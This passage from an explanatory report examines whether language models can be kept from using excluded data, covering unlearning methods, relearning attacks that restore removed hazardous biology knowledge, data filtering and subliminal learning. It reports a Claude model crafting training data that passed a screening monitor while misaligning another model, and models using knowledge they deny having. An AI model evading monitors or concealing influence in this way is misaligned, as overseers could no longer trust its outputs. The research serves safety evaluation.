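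Citations didn't reveal which answers came from memory. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those answers had a citation. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying them. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the researchers had removed the old value from every passage, so the software must also have missed plain contradictions. But their point holds for ordinary use. If the manual and the forum scan both give 45 newton-metres, checking the answer against the page can confirm that the page supports it but can't show whether the model got it there.

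A firm instruction can make a large difference to whether a model follows a document over its own memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 questions, each with a one-sentence document containing a false answer, and instructed them to use only the document. All five followed it 100% of the time. This is the best evidence for the retrieval claim, but the result depends on the test conditions. In a separate test without that instruction, the models first answered from memory and then saw a sentence that contradicted them. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 84% of the time and DeepSeek V3 only 53%. For the best-known facts, GPT-5.5's rate fell to 71%. A long conversation about pumps could easily lead a model to answer from memory before it sees a contradicting document.

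Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) got a less reassuring result in *Task Matters* when they instructed GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what the model had learned than when the passage agreed with it. These contradictions were extreme (one passage attributes the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party), whereas Jeripity Venkata only replaced a name with another of the same kind. Approved manuals are seldom absurd, so his result is probably the better guide for the firm.

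The firm's own fine-tuning could change how often the model answers from memory instead of from the text it is given. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller gave 31 open models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, then asked about them without saying which source to trust. Training after the base stage made the Qwen3 models, on average, 12.7 percentage points less likely to answer from memory, and one line of Mistral's models 20.9 points more likely. Rewording the question could change the rate by up to 95 points in a single model. A firm therefore has to test its finished product with its own prompts rather than rely on a figure from the base model's developer.

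A model must also do more than follow a page that contradicts its memory. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn something new from supplied material and apply it. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and most failures came from ignoring or misusing the material. Newer models may well do better. When the manual doesn't cover a topic, such as oiled threads, there is no contradiction for these tests to detect.

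### Told to forget everything after a date

Dates allow a cleaner test of whether an instruction can stop a model from using what it knows, because researchers know which facts came later. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models to act as if their knowledge ended in a certain year. The models answered about 82.5% of direct questions about later facts as if they didn't know the answer, and 70% of questions about new meanings of words.

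It dropped to 19.2% when the later event affected the answer without appearing in the question. For example, a model that has no information from after 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2020, as planned. Models tended to answer 2021, which depends on information about the pandemic. Models that reason at length before answering did better, with DeepSeek-R1 at about 70%.

Better prompts reduce failures but don't eliminate them. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and recall some dated facts before answering. In a test with 900 historical events, this raised a Llama model's success rate on yes-or-no questions about whether an event had happened from 72% to 89.5%.

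An answer can change and still contain leakage, so forecasting is a more sensitive test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions had been settled before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest after every cutoff. The researchers scored the models' forecasts by squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them.

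To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, which was before DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although the two models performed similarly on questions that were new to both. Leakage explains this difference better than question difficulty does.

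Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed it. Among the models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the explanations contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. This is compatible with the Olympics result, because Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the answer changed. Knowledge that never appears in the text can still improve a forecast slightly. Researchers who need a real cutoff can use models such as those in *DatedGPT* (2026), which were trained only on text up to a given date.

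Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, found that newer models also use knowledge they deny having. They had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models play consumers who had never heard of a product, and paired each real item with an invented twin, such as psyllium husk with "psyllyer humb". When asked whether they knew the real item, the simulated consumers never said yes in 96 questions at each of two models. But in a separate rating experiment with the same instruction, items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their twins on a seven-point scale, and household chemicals with a bad record scored 0.57 points lower. The matching was imperfect, so the sound of the names could explain some of these differences. Even so, the models seem to have retained some information about whether a chemical was dangerous while denying that they had heard of it.

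### Forgetting and abstaining

Fine-tuning can cause forgetting. Researchers have known since the 1980s that a neural network trained on one task after another may lose the earlier ones, and Gekhman and colleagues saw a mild case of this. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that low-rank adapters preserved a model's other abilities better than training all its parameters. Low-rank adapters, the firm's cheap option, therefore also remove less of what the model learned from the web.

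A lower score may only mean that the knowledge has become harder to reach. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) recovered some apparently lost abilities by making prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, for example by translating them into another language. But Llama's coverage of the novels never returned to the base model's 92%, so some of the text may be gone. Either way, the firm can't choose what the model loses. Heavy training on manuals might erase the forum scan, or it might leave the scan intact and erase the ability to convert newton-metres into foot-pounds.

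Training a narrow model to abstain gives the firm more control. The firm could add thousands of training questions that the manuals don't cover, each paired with a reply that the product cannot help. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao et al., 2023) takes a related approach, training models to express uncertainty about questions they would otherwise get wrong. But it sorts questions by whether the model answers them correctly, not by where the model learned the answer. If the base model had learned the correct torque from the forum scan, *R-Tuning* would train it to state the figure with confidence. To make the product abstain according to source, the firm would need a list of the facts that the base model learned only from the web, and it has no such list.

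Abstention can satisfy the behavioural reading of the isolation claim, at least for the kinds of questions the firm has tested. If the firm keeps the model on its own servers, it can also prevent customers from fine-tuning it or writing the start of its replies, which may be enough for many customers. Abstention is much less useful to an evaluator worried about a pathogen once the parameters are public, because anyone can download them and try what Liu and colleagues did to Llama.

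## Unlearning the excluded data after training

A developer about to publish a model's parameters cannot rely on refusals, so it may try to remove the unwanted knowledge from the parameters. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned from certain data. The developer supplies a *forget set*, the data whose influence should be removed, and usually a *retain set*, which represents everything the model should still be able to do. The pump firm might put the forum scan in the forget set and its licensed manuals in the retain set.

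### Exact and approximate unlearning

*Exact unlearning* gives the same result as retraining without the forget set, in the sense of counterfactual independence with ε = 0. The surest method is to retrain. Developers who plan ahead can reduce the computation this takes, for instance by training separate parts of a system on separate shards of data.

*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the finished model's parameters and aims to bring it close to the retrained model. For linear models, Guo and colleagues could prove a bound on the remaining difference. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that methods like Guo's need the Hessian, a table showing how the gradient for each parameter changes with every parameter. For a model with seven billion parameters, the table would have 49 billion billion entries. The usual methods for language models therefore have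 no such bound and are supported only by tests.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. The developer computes the loss on the forget set and moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that raises it:

θ_new = θ_old + η ∇L(θ_old)

Suppose the forget set contains "tighten the casing bolts to 45 newton-metres". The model gives every possible next token a score, which it converts into a probability. Each unlearning step lowers the score for "45" by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.10 when p = 0.90 and 0.999 when p = 0.001, so the push is about ten times as strong once the model has almost stopped producing "45". The push never stops, because the loss has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model quickly loses its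 general abilities and writes gibberish.

Developers usually add a second term that rewards good predictions on the retain set, but this only slows the damage. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, changes the first term instead. It comes from a way of training models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half and treats the text to be forgotten as the rejected answer. Its loss is the average over the forget set of

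(2/β) ln(1 + (p / p_start)^β)

where p is the probability that the model now gives the whole answer, p_start is the probability it gave before unlearning began, and β is a setting. Differentiating this gives the gradient ascent step multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β), with r = p / p_start

At the start r = 1, so w = 1 and the two methods make the same update. With β = 0.1, once each token in a 30-token answer has become ten times less likely, w has fallen to 0.002 and further updates barely change the model. On TOFU, a test built from the biographies of 200 invented authors, earlier methods struggled to make a model forget 10% of the authors without badly damaging it, while NPO gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget 50% of them.

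Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, interferes earlier in the calculation. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called a representation, to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed scrambling this list whenever the text concerns a forbidden subject. The RMU loss has two terms:

L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h(x) − h_start(x)‖²

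Here h(x) is the representation of a text x at one chosen layer, h_start(x) is that representation before unlearning, and E is an average over the named set. The first term pulls the representation of every forget text towards the same vector, which has length c and a random direction u, so that the later layers receive no useful information. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the representations of retain texts close to their original values.

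The random direction has to stay fixed. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried a close variant of RMU on the open model Zephyr-7B. They tested it on WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and cyberattack. With a fixed direction, the score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the direction changed at every step, the pulls in different directions largely cancelled and the score stayed at 53.1%.

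Unlearning changed only one matrix in each of three layers, about 2% of the model's parameters. The other 98% kept their exact values, so the forget set's effects on them remained.

### Removed or only hidden

A model that no longer states a fact may have lost it, or it may have kept the fact and lost the habit of stating it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact meaning to the difference. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949 and the training data gave that year. If unlearning has truly removed the date, nobody could tell from the unlearned parameters which of the two worlds the model came from. In symbols,

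I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) the parameters after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If I is above zero but the model no longer gives the answer, the developer has suppressed the fact and not removed it.

Nobody can compute I for a real model, so researchers use a *relearning test*, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on a fixed amount of data and measure how fast the knowledge returns. The result is hard to interpret if the model is tested on the same facts it was fine-tuned on, because it may just have learned them afresh. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned 785 such facts, fine-tuned the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. Any improvement on the 157 must therefore have come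 from information that was still in the parameters.

They ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods: gradient ascent plus a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They considered only unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. On facts from pretraining, the test recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for all three methods. That figure is a little inflated because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would count as 36% "recovery". But 88% is far above that, so most of the information had evidently stayed in the model.

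They also found that unlearned facts seem harder to recover if they were added by fine-tuning than if they came from pretraining. Tests like TOFU use facts about invented authors that the model learns only in fine-tuning, so they probably make unlearning look more robust than it would be for web text.

### Questions of the same shape

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that whether a model relearns forgotten facts in later training depends more on the form of the training sentences than on their subject. They took a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned the TOFU biographies and made it forget ten authors, until it no longer gave their full names when asked. They then fine-tuned it separately on two sets of questions. One set asked for other facts about the same ten authors, such as their prizes and birthplaces, and the other asked for the full names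 of different authors.

Fine-tuning on questions about the same authors recovered none of the missing names, even after 47 steps of 16 examples each, although many of those questions contained the name. Fine-tuning on questions about different authors recovered 20% of the names after 11 steps and 80% after 23. A reference model that had never been trained on the ten biographies stayed at 0% throughout with either set, so the recovered names did not come from the fine-tuning data.

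This seems to have happened because the model had mostly unlearned how to begin its answer. The answers that gave full names used similar wording, with openings such as "The full name of the author is", and the unlearning lowered the probability of those repeated words more than that of the names. When the researchers supplied the opening words, the model gave the right name about 90% of the time.

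The researchers also tested unlearning on knowledge from pretraining. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B unlearn Harry Potter trivia, then fine-tuned it on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday. The model's answers to ten Harry Potter questions recovered, sometimes to the level before unlearning. Fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter himself had little effect, even though the passages directly answered five of the ten questions.

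Suppose the pump firm manages to make the base model forget the forum scan, then fine-tunes it on 50,000 manuals full of sentences such as "Tighten the casing bolts to 60 newton-metres". Those sentences have the same form as the ones in the scan, so this ordinary, fully licensed fine-tuning could unintentionally undo the unlearning.

### Biology returns with cyber text

Dang and colleagues made Zephyr-7B forget biology and cyber material together, then fine-tuned it on five texts from one of the two forget sets. The table gives its accuracy on the WMDP questions.

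| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| After unlearning | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| After fine-tuning on five biology texts | 59.0% | 33.6% |
| After fine-tuning on five cyber texts | 58.1% | 42.3% |

Fine-tuning on five texts about computer security brought back the model's knowledge of biology. Those texts cannot have taught it biology, so the fine-tuning must have switched off the scrambling, which was the same for both subjects. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which was in neither forget set, did not bring the knowledge back, so fine-tuning does not always undo unlearning by accident.

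The recovery was much weaker when the researchers pulled the forget texts towards a meaningful direction, such as the one the model uses for refusals, instead of a random one. There, five cyber texts raised the biology score to between 27.6% and 34.3%. But a different attack, which compares the unlearned model with the original, raised it to between 62.5% and 63.8%. This attack is hardly a practical threat, because an attacker who has the original model doesn't need the unlearned one, but it shows that the biology knowledge was still in the parameters. Dang and colleagues say that their methods may be superficial masking, and they do not claim erasure.

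### A score of zero

Developers usually report unlearning as a drop in some score on the forget set. That is not enough to support an isolation claim, which requires the model to behave like the reference model, and a reference model does not score zero. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports results for a small Llama reference model, retrained without the biographies of two TOFU authors. Its answers still overlapped with the correct ones by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because much of the wording is easy to guess. The paper's unlearning method, also called BLADE, raises the model's uncertainty about each forgotten token up to a set level and then stops. It scored at least 0.80 on a combined measure of forgetting and general usefulness, while the retrained model scored only 0.655, so a high score on that measure does not show that a model is close to the reference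 model.

*BLADE* also puts all its changes in a low-rank adapter. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider this an advantage because switching off the adapter restores the original model, which makes mistakes easy to reverse. This is useful for a developer who must handle many deletion requests. But if the developer publishes the adapter as a separate file, anyone can reverse the unlearning by running the model without it.

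A very low score can draw attention to what the model was supposed to forget. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which questions were in the forget set of models that had unlearned facts about one person or about the relation between two parties. They had only the models' written answers and a list of questions that the models had not forgotten. Their program swapped names and question patterns, looked for unusual refusals, and made more queries where it found them.

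It identified the right target every time, across three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, three unlearning methods and three test datasets. With limits of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 queries on the three datasets, it reconstructed 86%, 95% and 87% of the forgotten questions, respectively. A reconstruction counted as correct if it shared the topic of a real forgotten question. About a third to two-fifths of the proposed questions were false alarms.

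For NPO on PISTOL, a dataset about relations between pairs of entities, the models' answers had an overlap of 0.000 with the forgotten ones, a perfect score by the usual standard. The program still reconstructed 96.1% of the questions. This attack recovers only questions, so it doesn't by itself show that the models kept the knowledge, though the average probability of 0.51 they still gave the forgotten answers hints that they did. The attack does show that they behaved differently from a model that had never seen the data, which wouldn't be expected to refuse those questions in particular. This difference can matter even if the knowledge is gone, because a user may guess that a merger is coming if a legal assistant refuses to discuss one particular pair of companies.

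The biology forget set for WMDP includes the papers used to write the benchmark's questions. A low score shows that the model has stopped correctly answering questions about those papers. It is weaker evidence that the model has forgotten a dangerous method described in a paper outside the forget set.

### The missing list

All these methods take a forget set as input. The pump firm claims that its model draws only on 50,000 manuals, so its forget set is all of the base model's pretraining data except what the manuals duplicate. The firm does not have that data. Even if it did, one pass of gradient ascent over it would take about as much compute as pretraining.

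Even perfect unlearning of everything outside the manuals would leave the firm with the reference model, which would be no use because it cannot understand a badly typed question. To keep the ability to understand such questions, the firm would have to put ordinary web text in the retain set, which would preserve the influence of data that its claim excludes. Better unlearning methods would not help, because the firm wants to remove the influence of web text while keeping an ability that depends on it.

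Shortening the list to only the forum scan also causes a problem, because the scan contains the same sentences as the licensed manual. Gradient ascent on the scan lowers the probability of "45", and training on the manual raises it again. The firm can remove the figure from the model or keep it, but it can't remove only the scan's contribution.

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities has an easier task, because she wants to exclude a limited subject and can at least begin to list what it covers. Her main doubt is whether unlearning methods remove what is on the list.

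### Making unlearning last

Researchers have responded to the relearning results in two ways. One is to design unlearning that survives further training. Yoon and colleagues rephrased the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the method could not work by suppressing a single pattern. After 50 unlearning steps, fine-tuning on questions of the original form no longer recovered any names, and supplying the opening words of the answer no longer worked either. The model also retained more information about authors outside the forget set. But these authors were invented for TOFU, and the model had been trained on them only in fine-tuning. A method that blocks one way of recovering information may also leave others open, as the refusal direction did for Zephyr.

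Other methods add noise or simulated tampering during unlearning, to train the model to stay ignorant of the excluded data when it is attacked. Dang and colleagues list half a dozen such methods from 2025 and 2026. The experiments described above attacked other methods, so they do not show how well these would hold up. These methods are also hard to test. Deeb and Roger note that some methods work by making fine-tuning itself slower or harder. A model treated in this way can do well on a relearning test with all its knowledge intact, and an attacker who fine-tunes it for longer than the tester did could then recover that knowledge.

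The other answer is distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. If the teacher has undergone unlearning and the student starts from random parameters, the student should not acquire knowledge that the teacher holds but never expresses, because it sees only the teacher's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues reported that this makes relearning much slower. They also trained an existing model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data, but a little fine-tuning brought the unwanted knowledge back. A model can therefore closely match the outputs of one that never saw the data and still hold the knowledge.

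Distillation takes a lot of compute. In its strongest version, the student starts as a heavily scrambled copy of the teacher. On small language and arithmetic tasks, this version matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining takes. A developer of a large model would need most of the compute of a new pretraining run, and the result would depend on how thoroughly the forgotten knowledge is suppressed in the teacher's outputs. A teacher that still gives forgotten answers a probability of 0.51 could pass them on to a student that learns from its probabilities.

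As of late 2026, neither approach has settled the question. Dang and colleagues wrote in November that what unlearning does inside a model is still controversial. For an evaluator, distillation looks more promising because it discards the old parameters instead of protecting them. It still would not make the pump firm's claim true, because the student model learns to read badly typed questions from a teacher that learned to do so from the web.

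## Leaving the excluded data out of pretraining

A developer that has not yet trained its model can remove the unwanted text before training, so it does not need unlearning. If the developer removes all of that text, the model satisfies provenance, the strictest reading of the isolation claim, and is the reference model that unlearning methods try to imitate. In practice, developers can't find every document they want to exclude, and some of the influence they want to avoid comes from documents they approved.

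### A filter for hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, some with and some without text about the kind of biology that WMDP tests. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages.

Their filter works in two stages. A language model first extracted a blocklist of 6,178 terms, such as names of viruses and laboratory techniques, from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. This stage clears about 92% of documents and takes almost no computation. A small classifier, trained on some 200,000 labelled documents, then gives each remaining document a probability of being hazardous, and the developer discards those above a chosen threshold. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the computation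 that training takes.

A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones. *Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that it catches, and *precision* is the share of caught documents that are hazardous. In a test by O'Brien and colleagues, the blocklist without the classifier had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it caught was harmless. Filtering the pretraining data this way removed 8.42% of the documents.

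These figures probably overstate the blocklist's performance. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous, surely a far larger share than on the web. Suppose that 1% of the 410 million pretraining documents, or 4.1 million, are hazardous. The blocklist removed about 34.5 million documents, so at most 12% of those would have been hazardous, and at a recall of 98.2% it would have missed about 73,000 hazardous documents. The recall figure also doesn't account for hazardous web pages that avoid the listed terms, because the blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test.

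Lowering the classifier's threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. In the last 50 billion tokens of training, the two-stage filter removed 2% of documents at a threshold of 0.5 and 5% at about 0.01. If a biology textbook contains one hazardous paragraph, a developer who filters whole documents must either keep the paragraph or discard the textbook. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore proposes filtering single tokens. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), gradient masking, which confines unwanted knowledge to parameters that the developer can delete, may handle missing labels better than filtering does.

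### What the filtered models lacked

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43% and the most strictly filtered model scored 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the scores were 36% and 24%, so the filtered model did no better than guessing. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the filtered model scored less than two points below the unfiltered one.

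The researchers then tried to teach the models the excluded knowledge by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, although it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations much as RMU does. One would expect this if the filtered models had to learn the facts from scratch, because language models learn unfamiliar facts slowly.

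O'Brien and colleagues don't present this as a permanent barrier. Their attack took 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. They think the attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training text. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using text it receives later. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the filtered models on them with and without the abstract. The models did well when given the abstract, because filtering had not affected their ability to read. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented them from answering this way, but no defence held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract. For an evaluator, a filtered model with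 a search tool is therefore a different product from the same model without one, although a person with the same search tool could often find the passage without the model.

Some developers of biological models, which learn from genomes or proteins, already rely on filtering. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the training data for ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) is the first study of how well this protection survives fine-tuning.

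### Openly licensed text

A developer can build a pretraining set from only the text it has permission to use, instead of filtering excluded text out of web data. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or carries an open licence, which lets anyone use and alter the work for any purpose. Their 30 sources include research papers, court decisions, program code, patents going back to 1782 and books published before 1929. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on this text, both called Comma, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Comma performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute.

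That is good evidence that openly licensed text is about as useful per token as the text Meta used. But it doesn't make Comma as capable as current models. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and developers have since trained much larger models on much more data. English text takes up about four bytes per token, so eight terabytes is roughly two trillion tokens before filtering, while a recent open-weight model might be trained on 15 trillion.

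Stricter licensing rules leave less text for training. KL3M, a family of models that a non-profit has certified for its licensing, draws on three terabytes of text, almost all of it government documents. Its makers reject even Wikipedia's licence, which requires adapted works to carry the same terms. In a controlled comparison, Kandpal and colleagues found that models trained on the Common Pile performed substantially better than models trained on KL3M's data. Less openly licensed text is available in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed collection in German, which combines 41 sources and has about 155 billion tokens, or 1% of 15 trillion.

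The pump firm could fine-tune Comma on its 50,000 manuals and tell customers that the product draws only on licensed or public-domain text. It could defend this isolation claim, but the product would be weaker. The claim would help rights holders more than airlines or hospitals, because openly licensed text isn't necessarily accurate. The Common Pile includes old books and years of chat from a Linux support channel, which may be unreliable sources of torque advice for a maintenance engineer.

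### Text up to a given date

Leaks are easy to detect when a cutoff date separates approved from excluded data. No document written by the end of 2015 can contain the date of an earthquake in 2017, so if a model supposedly trained only on such documents can reliably give that date, it must also have been trained on later text. Leaks are harder to detect when the data is divided by licence, because the same fact, such as the torque of the casing bolts, often appears in both approved and excluded documents.

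A tester could ask the model for the day of the year on which each of 1,000 earthquakes after the data cutoff struck. A model with no leaked data should get about three right by chance, and would get ten or more right less than once in a thousand tests. Questions about elections and championships are less suitable because a model that forecasts well can sometimes answer them correctly without leaked data.

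The DatedGPT models have such cutoffs, and *Common Corpus* (2025), another large collection of openly licensed text, gives the year of creation for its historical documents so that others can build more such models. But a document may contain text newer than its date. A library may date a novel to 1880 although the scanned edition has a preface from 2005, and a web page first posted in 2014 may carry comments from last week. Retelling is less of a problem for dates than for licences, because an approved document can't summarise an event that hasn't happened yet. This makes the date test cleaner than any test available to the pump firm, but it also means that a model can pass it while the same developer's licence checks fail.

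### Excluded content in approved documents

A document can have a valid licence and still contain material that the licence doesn't cover. Kandpal and colleagues warn that a US government report in the public domain may quote passages from a book in copyright. Similarly, several large sets of web text carry an open licence that applies only to the collection as a whole, while each page's author keeps their rights.

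Labels can also be wrong. Sometimes a person who doesn't own a work reposts it under a free licence, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. If the person who uploaded the pump manual in 2014 chose a site that attaches such a licence to everything, a program that searches for licence notices would accept the scan. The program would also accept a page of unlicensed text that credits one freely licensed photograph. Kandpal and colleagues therefore checked the thousand largest websites in their sample by hand, selected over 2,000 YouTube channels individually, and dropped several popular sources whose labels they didn't trust. They still expect that some mistakes got through.

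Text written by other models is harder to deal with. A model trained on the web can write a pump textbook, and its developer can release the book under an open licence. Any model trained on the book then learns some of what the first model learned from the web. Kandpal and colleagues excluded datasets of this kind, partly because the validity of such licences is unsettled. Unlabelled machine-written text, which turns up on ordinary web pages, is much harder to keep out.

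### Influence that no reader can see

Model-written text can even pass on traits that it never mentions, an effect first described in 2025 and called *subliminal learning*. In the Nature version of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

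It worked only when the teacher and the student had the same base model, or base models that behaved almost identically. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain why. In a simplified form, suppose that both start from the same parameters and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ_T. Let J be the table showing how the model's outputs on some unrelated prompt change with each parameter. The teacher's step shifts those outputs by about JΔ_T. A student that trains to match the shifted outputs takes the step

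Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The dot product of the two steps is then

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖²

which is never negative. Except in the rare case where it is exactly zero, the student moves in a direction that also improves it at whatever the teacher was learning, although the prompt had nothing to do with it. If the student starts from other parameters, it has a different J, and the product can have either sign.

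Isolation claims are mostly about knowledge, not simple traits like a love of owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether something closer to knowledge could pass from a teacher model to a student. They trained the teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary rule that no pretraining text could contain, and then had it write word lists and answers to everyday questions. The teacher accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token accounted for 38%, compared with 27% for a straight-line fit to the data. A student trained only on the words the teacher wrote learned the format of the answers but accounted for none of the variation. An existing skill passed more easily, as training on the written answers of a teacher that was good at counting letters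 raised a student's counting accuracy from 27% to 60%.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in an open-weight Qwen model the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters instead of a low-rank adapter. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the prompt. With one adapter trained under Qwen's standard instructions, the model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers. When the researchers removed those instructions, the rate fell to 13%, close to the normal 9%. They could not examine the GPT models, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning works. Even if the effect occurs only with adapters, it would still affect the many firms that fine-tune with them.

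Subliminal learning depends on the two models sharing a starting point. A model trained from random parameters is unlikely to share one with the model that wrote some of its data, because its developer is unlikely to have used the same random numbers. Subliminal learning also poses little risk to the pump firm, because web data has already influenced its base model. The risk is greater for a developer that keeps two versions of one filtered model, a public one and another with added virology for vetted scientists. If the second version writes or edits training text for the first, it could pass on some of its traits.

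A model that only edits training text can still pass on its preferences to a model trained on that text. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had a model with a favourite animal paraphrase ordinary text, and removed paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning. Training a student model on the rest still raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. A firm that has a model tidy up its licensed documents should therefore record which model it used, because the licences and the text will look the same whichever one it was.

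Deliberate attacks are less limited. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of data poisoning that works whichever model produced the data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) showed that a Claude model with repeated access to a screening monitor could write training data that passed the monitor and still made a small model misaligned. Both results concern changes in behaviour, so they don't show that a disguised virology paper could get past a filter. But they do mean that passing a content filter is weak evidence that data has no hidden influence on a model.

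### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering by training the model against the documents that the filter removes. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to about a billion parameters. They ranked web documents by medical content, removed the top 20% of the text, and trained on the rest. After every 50 steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

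They measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical papers and counting the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on similar papers. The table gives the results for the largest models. Its last column shows how much worse each model was than the unfiltered model at biology questions before this fine-tuning.

| Method | Tokens needed | Relative to filtering | Added loss on biology questions |
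|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 | 0.44 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| Filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 0.59 |

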